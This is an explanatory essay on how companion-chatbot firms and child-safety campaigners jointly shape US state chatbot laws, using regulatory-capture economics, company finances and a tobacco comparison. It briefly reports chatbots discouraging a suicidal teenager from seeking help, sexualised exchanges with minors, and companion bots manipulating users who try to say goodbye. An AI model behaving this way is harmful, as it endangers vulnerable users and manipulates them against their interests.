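# How companies and moral campaigners together shape laws on AI companions

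## AI companions and the theory of why firms and campaigners back the same laws

A companion chatbot is an AI system that answers in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, such as friendship, romance or emotional support, across many conversations. Some products are built mainly for this purpose, including Replika, which offers an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI, which offers a large cast of characters to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT can fill the same role if users treat them that way. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. Bereaved parents and child-safety groups have pressed for such laws, and companies that sell chatbots have sometimes done so too. Decades ago, economists explained why a firm might support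 a law that restricts its own trade. Their theory gives some guidance on which firms will do so and which details of a bill they will care about.

### What the law counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) set out an early and influential definition of a companion chatbot. It covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet "a user's social needs", for instance by showing human-like features and keeping up a relationship across multiple interactions. The test is what the system can do, regardless of what its maker built or advertised it for. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research or similar work; video-game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex; and stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither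 sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026, keeps this definition, according to the bill text on GovBuddy's tracking page, *SB 1119* (2026).

A definition based on a chatbot's capabilities can cover many products. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*, warned that California's might include website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes. New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's memory of the user and its unprompted messages. California's has neither element, which makes it slightly broader, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Even officials disagree about which chatbots count as companions. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Companion Chatbots* (2026),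 a staff analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, contrasts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.AI, whose makers designed them to form lasting personal bonds. JCOTS rejects that distinction as meaningless for policy, because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both kinds of product share. A narrow definition puts the cost of a law on specialist companion firms, while a wide one extends it to the largest AI companies.

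Many people use chatbots for companionship, though estimates depend heavily on the question asked. JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. It also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which about a third of respondents had sought emotional support from a chatbot within the past year. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* gives much higher figures for American teenagers, nearly three in four of whom have tried an AI companion and half of whom use one regularly. Those numbers match a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigns for chatbot laws. The three-in-four figure includes teenagers who have tried a companion but don't rely on one.

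Two deaths did most to bring AI companions before legislatures. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee describes his exchanges with a chatbot as highly sexualised and emotionally intense, and says the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after many conversations about suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Senate Bill 243 was already before the California legislature when Raine died, and Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* credits his death, together with reports of "romantic" chats between Meta's chatbot and children, with drawing public attention to the bill. When it became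 law, CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures* quoted Garcia as saying, "Finally, there is a law that requires companies to protect their users". Setzer had been talking to a purpose-built companion and Raine to a general assistant, so a law limited to products sold as companions would have covered only Setzer's case.

### Bans and design-based rules

A categorical ban prohibits companies from offering a whole class of product, either to everyone or to a group such as minors. For example, the GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would prohibit companies from providing AI companions to anyone under 18. A design-based rule lets companies offer the product but requires or prohibits particular features.

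Senate Bill 243 is a design-based rule. An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must keep a protocol for suicidal conversations that includes referral to a crisis line, and from July 2027 it must report each year how many such referrals it made. For users it knows are minors, it must also send a break reminder at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law also creates a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

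Design-based rules and bans for minors can overlap. If the required features cost enough, or the risk from lawsuits seems high enough, a company subject to a design-based rule may choose to ban minors itself. Adam's Law allows this choice. Most of its duties apply only to operators that admit children, while those that exclude them must mainly determine users' ages and publish how they do so. A legal ban for minors also requires some form of age assurance, and the method a legislature accepts may matter as much to companies as the ban itself.

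### Who organises, and what they ask for

In a 1965 book on collective action, the economist Mancur Olson argued that a common interest does not by itself lead a group to act. Members of a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they contribute, so self-interested members leave the work to others unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward. Small groups escape this problem more easily. Suppose a rule costs 50 million users $2 a year each and transfers the $100 million to four firms. Few users would give up an afternoon to save $2, but each firm has an average of $25 million a year at stake and will pay for lobbyists. Groups with concentrated gains therefore tend to prevail over groups with diffuse costs, even when the losers vastly outnumber the winners.

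George Stigler applied this reasoning to regulation. According to ProMarket's (2021) account of his influence, his conclusion that compact producer groups will out-organise consumers came from Olson. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries try to obtain the state's power to coerce for their own use, and that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". An industry may want four things from the state: cash subsidies, control over entry by new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help in fixing prices. In return, it gives the political party votes and resources such as campaign money.

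The most useful part of Stigler's article explains why industries usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies: a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it. As an example of a barrier, he pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler's evidence varied in strength. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler predicted that states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were good. The limits followed that pattern, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These correlations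 do not show who asked for the laws. The rules in Texas and Louisiana come closer to showing it, because they allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only half as much on trucks that served two or more and therefore competed with the trains. Stigler conceded that the results of a similar test on occupational licensing were "not robust".

Stigler also did not think that industries get everything they want. He observed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. Later writers have often reduced his argument to the single idea of regulatory capture, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in his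 own article.

### The politician's trade-off

Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model in 1976, and in doing so explained why the industry seldom wins outright. His politician chooses a regulated price, $p$, so as to get as much political support, $M$, as possible. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent it, and grows with the industry's profit, $\pi$, because producers repay the favour. Profit depends in turn on the price and on costs, $c$:

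$$\text{maximise } M(p, \pi) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi = f(p, c)$$

At the best price for the politician,

$$M_{\pi} \cdot f_p = -M_p$$

The left side is the support that producers add when the price rises by a dollar, which is the extra profit, $f_p$, times the support that each dollar of profit brings, $M_\pi$. The right side is the support that consumers withdraw. The politician keeps raising the price until the two are equal.

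A monopolist's price maximizes profit, so a small cut from that price costs producers almost nothing and still pleases consumers. A politician who needs any consumer support will therefore set the price below the monopoly level. Suppose buyers want $10 - p$ units at price $p$, and each unit costs $2 to make. Competition would bring the price to $2, and a monopolist would charge $6. If each dollar of profit earns the politician one unit of support and each dollar added to the price loses four, the best price for the politician is $4, midway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

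Now suppose that voters come to believe the regulation protects children and so resent the higher price less. Each dollar added to the price then loses the politician only two units of support, and the best price rises to $5. The industry is the same as before, but the moral case lets the politician deliver its gain while losing less support. In practice many chatbots are free, so the "price" has to include whatever else users give up, such as features, privacy or choice, but the trade-off has the same form.

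### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle put the moral case at the centre of the theory. He had gone to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut that day. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

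Yandle's story is more an illustration than a finding, since he cited no record of a bootlegger lobbying for anything. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers* refers to actual bootleggers and Baptists who worked together, but the theory holds even if they never met, as long as both gain from the same law and each supplies something the other lacks. In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle described his idea as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman. He argued that neither campaign money nor moral appeals can secure a law alone, though he claimed this only for regulation that lasts.

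The 1999 article adds that Baptists care about the principle of a law and bootleggers about its details. A Baptist might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but a bootlegger never would, because he wants less competition and the same demand. The Baptists then help to police the rule, which saves the bootleggers the trouble. Applied to chatbots, the theory implies that parents will judge a law by whether it protects children, while companies will focus on the definition of a companion, the exemptions, the method of age assurance and who may sue.

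Yandle's clearest example of a legal detail that profits some firms is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned low-sulphur coal. Plants that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to pay for low-sulphur coal from the West. Producers of dirtier eastern coal celebrated, as did most environmental groups.

### When a costly rule pays

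Firms that gain in this way are raising rivals' costs, a term from work that the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman published in 1983. The condition is simple. A firm earns its price minus its unit cost on each sale. If a rule raises the market price by $\Delta p$ and the firm's own unit cost by $\Delta c$, then, with sales unchanged, the firm gains when

$$\Delta p > \Delta c$$

The condition is harder to meet if the higher price drives buyers away, and easier if the firm gains customers from failing rivals. Whether the firm meets it therefore depends on how its burden compares with that of the competitors whose costs or departure push up the price.

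Whether a company gains from regulation often depends on its size. If a law required every chatbot operator to run a safety programme costing $2 million a year, a company with 20 million subscribers would spend ten cents on each, while a company with 20,000 would spend $100. Small operators might then close or raise their prices. If that raised the market price of a subscription by $1 a year, the small company would lose $99 per subscriber and the large one would gain 90 cents, even if it had publicly called the rule a burden. Real compliance costs are not entirely fixed, because lawsuits and crisis referrals increase with the number of users. But much of the cost of risk assessments and reporting systems is fixed, and Senate Bill 243 has no exemption for small operators.

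Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays Peltzman's later examples. The American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective costs a great deal, and established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman allows that such rules may do good on balance. A rule can protect the public and shelter incumbents at the same time, so a large company's profit from a safety law is not evidence that the law fails.

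The protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s shows how much a company can gain from regulation. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to comply with the rules, but the same rules kept its competitors from logging more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices soared. Yandle quotes a newspaper report that the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% in a year, to $86.6 million, on "owl-driven profits". Weyerhaeuser also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. This is strong evidence that the company had an interest in the rules and made some effort to extend them, but it does not establish that the company caused the protections, which followed a series of court decisions.

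Unlike a costly design-based rule, which raises unit costs, a categorical ban takes away sales. A firm gains from such a ban mainly by selling whatever the excluded customers turn to next.

### Four ways to form the alliance

Yandle and the economist Adam Smith (a modern namesake) extended the theory in a 2014 book, also called *Bootleggers and Baptists*. They distinguish four modes of alliance. In the covert mode, the firm uses the moral language itself and there may be no Baptist, as when a domestic industry says import limits would protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods. In the noncooperative mode, according to Carolina Journal's summary of the book, the two sides pursue similar ends without working together. Another account ties this mode to a split within an industry, where firms with newer technology side with campaigners against firms with older technology. The two accounts are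 compatible, since a divided industry is likely to produce support that nobody arranged, but each requires different evidence.

In the cooperative mode, one group helps another directly, as when a company donates to a campaign group. In the coordinated mode, a politician assembles the coalition and adjusts the law until enough interests join. Smith and Yandle devote a chapter to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-care law. In their account, Obama repeatedly reshaped it to win over parts of the health industry while criticising big business in public. The law has also been used as an example of the cooperative mode, because insurers, large retailers, unions and health activists campaigned for it together. The modes are therefore better suited to describing conduct at a particular moment than to classifying whole laws, and one bill may involve several of them before the governor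 signs it.

### Telling capture from influence

Companies lobby on nearly every law that affects them, and legislators often need their expertise, so industry influence on a law does not by itself amount to capture. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss reserve the word for cases in which an industry, through its own deliberate action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a defensible account of what the public interest required, and to show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused the shift.

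Many familiar accusations of capture fail this demanding test. A company's support for a law is not enough to meet it, and neither is a late amendment that the company likes, because legislators may have decided independently that the earlier draft was too broad or would not survive in court. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, in which industry influence makes a regulation less valuable but the regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no such regulation or a quite different one.

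For companion chatbots, the hardest part of applying the theory is establishing what would serve the public interest. JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though it judged the observable risks serious enough to justify legislation. It is hard to show how much the public lost when a legislature chose a three-hour reminder over a stricter rule if nobody can say with confidence how much good the reminder does.

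The industry's actions are easier to trace, but lobbying filings give only an outline. Under federal law, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists report a total every quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and list the issues and bills they worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted. They do not have to divide the total between bills. If a company's lobbyists worked on chip exports, copyright and one chatbot bill in the same quarter, it reports a single sum, and a reader cannot tell how much of it went to the chatbot bill. The company also does not have to disclose whether it supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed. The totals exclude advertising aimed at the general public. California's quarterly reports also list bills beside overall payments and do not require a position.

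Researchers have to find each group's position in other sources, mainly letters, testimony and committee analyses. For example, the California Assembly Judiciary Committee listed children's advocacy groups among the supporters of Senate Bill 1119 in June 2026, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups among its opponents. Such lists need care because the positions apply to a particular version of the bill, here the one amended on 28 April, and because a trade association can oppose a bill that some of its members privately welcome. The most informative record is usually a dated request for a specific change, compared with the next version of the bill.

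## Which companies gain and lose from bans and from design rules

A company's sources of revenue can help explain its position on a chatbot bill. An app that earns money from long, intimate conversations has far more to lose from a limit on simulated romance than an assistant that mostly helps people with homework and emails. Businesses that run no chatbots can profit if a law requires chatbot companies to buy age checks or audits.

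### Specialist companion apps

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so court filings show its finances in unusual detail. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports figures from the sworn declaration of its chief executive, Colin Adams. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it brought in $5.3 million, roughly half from subscriptions and half from advertising, while losing $8–9 million a month. It therefore earned about 44 cents per user that month, for as much as 60 hours of use. Advertising income tends to rise with time on the app, so a rule that shortens conversations would reduce it.

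Nobody knows how many of those users were children. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of state attorneys general cited company records in which 2.1 million of 21.6 million American accounts, just under 10%, listed an age below 18. The states think the true number is higher because the company did not adequately check ages between 2022 and 2025 and probably counted many children as adults.

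Other specialists earn more from each user or depend less on advertising. Chai AI (2026), which makes a rival app, put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million in July 2026. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates that Replika earns $24–30 million a year from about 2 million monthly users, all of it from subscriptions. That is $12–15 per user, at least twice what Character.AI was making. Private companies such as the developer of Nomi, another companion app, do not have to publish accounts, so outside estimates are often the only figures available.

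Replika's history suggests that romance is commercially valuable to such a business. In February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Paying users protested, and the company restored the feature for existing customers within two months.

Most companion apps are much smaller than any of these. American Action Forum's *AI Companions*, a think-tank analysis, cites a count of 337 revenue-earning companion apps worldwide in 2025, 128 of them released that year, with combined expected mobile revenue of $120 million. An equal split would give each app about $356,000, and even one outside audit could be a serious expense for a business that size.

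### General assistants and social platforms

OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026). That is nearly 800 times Character.AI's rate in August. ChatGPT's advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by September, according to *ChatGPT Ads passes $1B run rate in 200 days* (Daws, 2026). That is only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue, so the company would lose little money if users spent somewhat less time on ChatGPT.

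It is less clear how much teenagers use ChatGPT for companionship. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom that, in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These teenagers may also ask it for comfort, so the figure does not show that emotional use is rare.

A ban for minors would mainly oblige Anthropic to check ages more carefully, because its terms have long restricted its Claude assistant to adults. Google is in a somewhat different position because it has a general assistant, an app store and a link to the specialist market through its 2024 agreement to license Character.AI's language model.

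Among the social platforms, Meta offers AI characters in its apps, Snap offers an assistant called My AI in Snapchat, and xAI sells animated companions, some of them flirtatious, through its Grok assistant. None of these companies reports revenue from its characters separately, so it is hard to say how much they depend on the characters. The Decoder reported that Character.AI's users at one time spent 80 minutes a day in the app, compared with 70 on Instagram, and suggested that this helped explain Mark Zuckerberg's growing interest in personalised chatbots. A platform that sells advertising can run such characters at a loss if they keep people on its service, but Character.AI had no larger business to cover its losses.

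### App stores, age checks and audits

Apple and Google take a commission on much of what companion apps earn through their stores, and they can refuse to carry an app. Chai was waiting for Apple to review its latest version when it announced its $100 million in revenue. The stores would lose some commission if minors were banned from companion apps, but they would lose much more if a law made them responsible for checking ages.

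Age-assurance vendors gain whenever a law treats children differently from adults, because companies have to check every user's age to identify the children. The size of the gain depends on which methods the law accepts. Sacra reports that Character.AI planned to use biometric scans or government identity documents. According to Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens*, OpenAI combines a user's stated age with signals from their account and behaviour, asks for verification in some cases, and defaults to the teenage version when unsure.

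Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor charges 50 cents per age check and a service has 20 million users. If the law requires a document or face scan from everyone, the service pays the vendor $10 million. If the law accepts age estimates, and the company's own software handles all but 5% of users, it pays $500,000. Large companies with plenty of user data therefore have a reason to favour estimates, and vendors have a reason to argue that estimates are unreliable.

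Auditors gain most directly from Adam's Law, which requires independent audits. They would gain more if legislators limited the work to licensed firms, since licensing keeps out competitors, as Stigler described. Therapists have a similar interest in laws on chatbots that give mental-health advice.

### Gains and losses under five rules

The entries below are inferences from these figures and from the theory of raising rivals' costs, not measurements. "Gain" means an advantage over competitors, even if the company's own costs rise. "Open-ended liability" means a right to sue with no cap on damages and no protection for companies that followed the rules.

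| Business | Ban for minors | Ban on simulated romance | Disclosure and crisis referral | Mandatory audits | Open-ended liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants | Gain if the definition leaves them out; heavy loss if it includes them | Small loss | Small cost; gain over small rivals | Small cost; gain over small rivals | Heavy loss |
| Social platforms | Lose teenage users of AI characters; lose more under a broad definition | Moderate loss if they sell romance | Small cost | Small cost; gain over small rivals | Heavy loss |
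| Specialist companion apps | Loss grows with the share of minors | Heaviest loss | Moderate cost | Heavy cost for small firms | Threat to survival |
| App stores | Lose some commission; heavy cost if they must check ages | Lose some commission | Little effect | Little effect | Loss if courts hold distributors responsible |
| Age-assurance vendors | Large gain | Gain if the ban covers only minors | Gain if minors get extra protections | Little effect | Gain, as companies buy checks for their defence |
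| Auditors | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Large gain | Gain, as companies buy audits for their defence |

Liability is the rule most likely to unite large and small chatbot companies in opposition, though they fear it for different reasons. A very large judgment would bankrupt a small app, and the court could collect only what the app had. OpenAI or Google could pay in full, which makes them more attractive defendants. This may also make large companies more cautious. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI quotes the company's co-founder Noam Shazeer, who used to work at Google, on why Google had not released a similar chatbot. He said in 2023 that large companies have "concerns around launching products that can say anything", and he thought a start-up could move faster.

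Character.AI's bankruptcy is limited evidence of how liability affects companies. The company settled several suits over harm to teenagers, faced Kentucky's action and told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure. But it also said that the business would have been unsustainable even without those costs, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) support this. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Lawsuits and regulators also frightened off investors, who might otherwise have kept covering the shortfall. In December the company, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, accepted a bid of just over $32 million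 for the platform, subject to court approval.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A small companion company earns $30 million a year, and a large company that runs a social platform popular with teenagers earns $10 billion. A new law requires each to run a safety programme costing $2 million a year.

The programme costs the small company 6.7% of its revenue and the large one 0.02%. If both would otherwise keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small company's profit falls from $3 million to $1 million and the large company's from $1 billion to $998 million. The large company gains overall if the law drives away enough small competitors to bring it more than $2 million in extra profit.

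Now suppose the legislature exempts companies with revenue below $50 million. The small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $2 million, so the small company has the advantage. The expense is still minor for the large company, but it no longer gains from its rivals' difficulties. A company with revenue of $51 million now loses out, because it must spend 3.9% of that revenue on a programme that a competitor with $49 million can skip. These effects matter in practice because Adam's Law contains a revenue threshold.

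A ban on companion products for minors works differently. Suppose that minors make up 30% of the small company's users and 35% of the large company's, but that only 3% of the large company's users are minors who talk to its AI characters. Suppose also that those minors would leave the platform if they lost access to the characters. If every user brings in the same revenue, the ban costs the small company $9 million, or 30% of its revenue, and the large company $300 million, or 3%.

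If the legislature defines "companion" broadly enough to cover the assistant built in throughout the platform, the large company has to turn away all minors. It then loses 35% of its revenue, a larger share than the small company loses. With an exemption for chatbots inside larger services, the ban would not affect the platform at all.

| Rule (invented figures) | Company earning $30 million | Company earning $10 billion |
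|---|---|---|
| $2 million programme for everyone | 6.7% of revenue | 0.02% |
| Same programme, small companies exempt | 0% | 0.02% |
| Ban for minors, narrow definition | 30% ($9 million) | 3% ($300 million) |
| Ban for minors, broad definition | 30% ($9 million) | 35% ($3.5 billion) |

Even under the narrow definition, the large company loses over 30 times as much money as the small one, so it has much more reason to pay for lobbyists. It could not make up the loss by attracting the small company's teenagers, who are worth at most $9 million. A company with a general assistant and no companion characters is best placed to profit from a narrow ban, because it loses nothing and some of the excluded teenagers will probably turn to it.

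The example probably overstates how much money companies make from minors, since few children pay for subscriptions. Character.AI's monthly revenue peaked in August 2026, nine months after the company stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters. New advertising and heavier marketing account for at least part of that growth, so it doesn't show that the restriction didn't reduce revenue.

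### What companies did before the law required it

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would limit open-ended chats for users under 18 to two hours a day, then end them completely in late November. In *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, Nolan (2025) linked the decision to several lawsuits accusing the company of endangering children. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that minors can easily evade the restriction with a false birthdate, and that a feature called Stories still lets them set up romantic and violent scenarios.

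Meta followed in January 2026, announcing that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. A ban for minors would require roughly the same arrangement if it defined "companion" narrowly.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The company said it would automatically apply this version to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its software estimates to be under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers also get break reminders, and parents can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

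Thirteen days later, the California legislature passed Adam's Law. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, the law requires companies to determine users' ages, give parents tools to limit use, undergo independent audits and stop using children's chats to target ads at them. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI supported the bill and described ChatGPT for Teens as putting its own commitments into practice.

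A company in this position gains from the law because it has already paid for most of what the law requires. Its extra unit cost, $\Delta c$ in the earlier condition, is close to zero, while its competitors still have to build age checks and parental controls. The law also helps the company keep its customers. If its chatbot refuses to flirt with teenagers and a competitor's does not, some teenagers will switch, but a law that forbids both from flirting removes that reason to switch.

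The law can also make a company's promise more credible. The attorneys general complained that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them at any time. A parent choosing between chatbots has the same worry about any company's policy, and a legal duty partly relieves it. In exchange, the company faces legal penalties as well as bad publicity if it breaks its own policy.

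We can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI's product influenced the bill or the reverse. The bill had been public for months when ChatGPT for Teens appeared, so OpenAI could have designed the new version to match it, but the company had introduced parental controls and age prediction before August. The match is also incomplete. OpenAI's letter supports independent audits but does not claim that the company already undergoes them, though an audit costs little for a company of its size.

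### The industry's case for design rules

Companies have an interest in preferring design rules to bans, but there is also a reasonable case that design rules serve the public better. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, makes this case in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*. It argues that companions can tutor children patiently, give people a safe place to try out parts of their personality, and offer support when no friend is awake. A ban removes these benefits along with the harms. American Action Forum adds that some studies found companions reduced loneliness nearly as much as talking to another person.

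Design rules can also target particular harmful features. Researchers at Harvard Business School found that when users say goodbye, companion chatbots often try to keep them from leaving by telling them it's too soon or ignoring the farewell. A legislature could forbid that behaviour and leave the rest of the product alone. ITIF supports such rules, including limits on rewards that resemble gambling, clear notice that the chatbot is not human, and the involvement of licensed professionals in mental-health chatbots. It opposes Minnesota's proposal to bar minors from recreational chatbots and North Carolina's proposed "duty of loyalty" to users. It argues that companies unsure what the duty of loyalty means would restrict all users to be safe.

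ITIF's case is weakest on evasion. Children can get round a ban or a special teenage version in the same ways, so evasion is hardly a reason to prefer one to the other. ITIF says they will get round a ban with their parents' details or with software that hides their location, and Kentucky's allegations about false birthdates suggest that many would. A rule that protects users of every age avoids the problem, though it also affects adults who want an AI partner.

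Design rules also depend on knowing which features do harm. JCOTS found little evidence on that, and a company forbidden to use one trick can look for another that keeps people talking. A ban requires less knowledge of the product. If the evidence stays poor, the choice depends largely on whether legislators would rather risk depriving teenagers of something useful or exposing them to something dangerous. Industry groups have stressed the first risk, and losing teenage users would also cost their members money.

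### Predictions for the later cases

If these incentives drive what companies do, the record should show several patterns.

- Large companies will accept disclosure, crisis referrals and audits much more readily than a private right of action. If they fight cheap safety duties as hard as they fight lawsuits, compliance costs matter less than the theory suggests.
- Makers of general assistants will spend more effort on the definition of "companion" than on whether minors should have companions at all. They will oppose a ban that covers them and stay quiet about one that doesn't.
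- Companies will support duties that match their existing products and ask legislators to remove the others. OpenAI's letter praised the California bill for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which is a feature of ChatGPT.
- Large companies will resist exemptions for small firms if they value regulation mainly as a burden on rivals. If they let such exemptions pass without objection, that motive is probably weak.
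- Companies with their own age-estimation software will ask for flexible standards, and vendors will ask for stricter proof of age. Makers of apps will try to shift the duty to app stores.
- Bans will pass more easily when they fall on small specialist companies than when they reach a large company's main product, even if campaigners push equally hard for both.

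## Tobacco: why the largest cigarette maker supported regulation

Tobacco is an unusually well-documented case of a dominant company supporting regulation of its own product, because lawsuits forced the cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal papers. In the late 1990s the companies together fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had claimed the power to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris, the largest of them and the maker of Marlboro, decided to seek regulation in February 2000, a month before the Supreme Court ruled for the companies. It spent most of the next decade promoting a federal law that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also wanted, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Congress passed this law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in June 2009.

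### The 1998 settlement

In 1994 states began suing cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smokers. The four largest companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. Under this Master Settlement Agreement, they promised to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. The Campaign's Matthew Myers negotiated the public-health terms, according to *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy* (Weiss, 2024).

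The companies expected to recover the payments by raising prices, but a competitor that had not signed could then undercut them. To deal with this, each state passed a law requiring non-signers to deposit a fixed sum in escrow for every cigarette they sold there. The sum reached about 1.9 cents in 2007, or 38 cents a pack, before adjustment for inflation. The money stays in escrow for 25 years to cover any judgment or settlement, and whatever is left then goes back to the company. A state that did not pass and enforce such a law risked losing part of its settlement income.

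The escrow rule has a public justification, because without it a small company could sell cigarettes for years and close before anyone sued it. The rule also removed most of the price advantage held by companies that hadn't signed the settlement. Small companies could avoid escrow by joining the settlement, and those that joined early paid only on sales above roughly their existing market share.

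The settlement gave the states a financial interest in cigarette sales too, because the payments they receive depend on those sales. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) reports the criticism that this created "perverse incentives".

### What Philip Morris wanted

Philip Morris ranked second on *Fortune* magazine's list of admired American companies in 1990 and 147th in 1997. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, searched the company's internal papers to find out why it came to support FDA regulation. Its poor reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports their finding that the company wanted regulation "on its own terms" and planned to set itself apart from other cigarette makers and divide the public-health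 groups. In the company's market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

Barker also reports, from the same research, that Philip Morris thought regulation was inevitable and preferred that Congress write it while Republicans controlled it. According to Landman, a researcher who studies tobacco documents, a confidential 1998 paper by Mark Berlind, one of the company's lawyers, had already recommended supporting regulation to preserve the status quo.

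The papers cover reputation and lawsuits more than beating Reynolds. The evidence for a competitive motive comes mostly from Philip Morris's rivals and the text of the law. In *Compromise or Capitulation*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which the company led.

The alliance with the Campaign took years to form. In 2001 Myers called a bill that Philip Morris supported a "sham". The bill that became the Act first appeared in 2004. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2008) describes the months of negotiation before it, in which lawmakers tried to balance the interests of health groups and Philip Morris. This is close to what Smith and Yandle call the coordinated mode, in which politicians assemble the coalition. The bill failed in three successive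 Congresses before the Senate approved it by 79 votes to 17. In *FDA set to get tobacco powers*, the Los Angeles Times quoted Myers calling it "the strongest anti-tobacco measure the Congress of the United States has ever passed".

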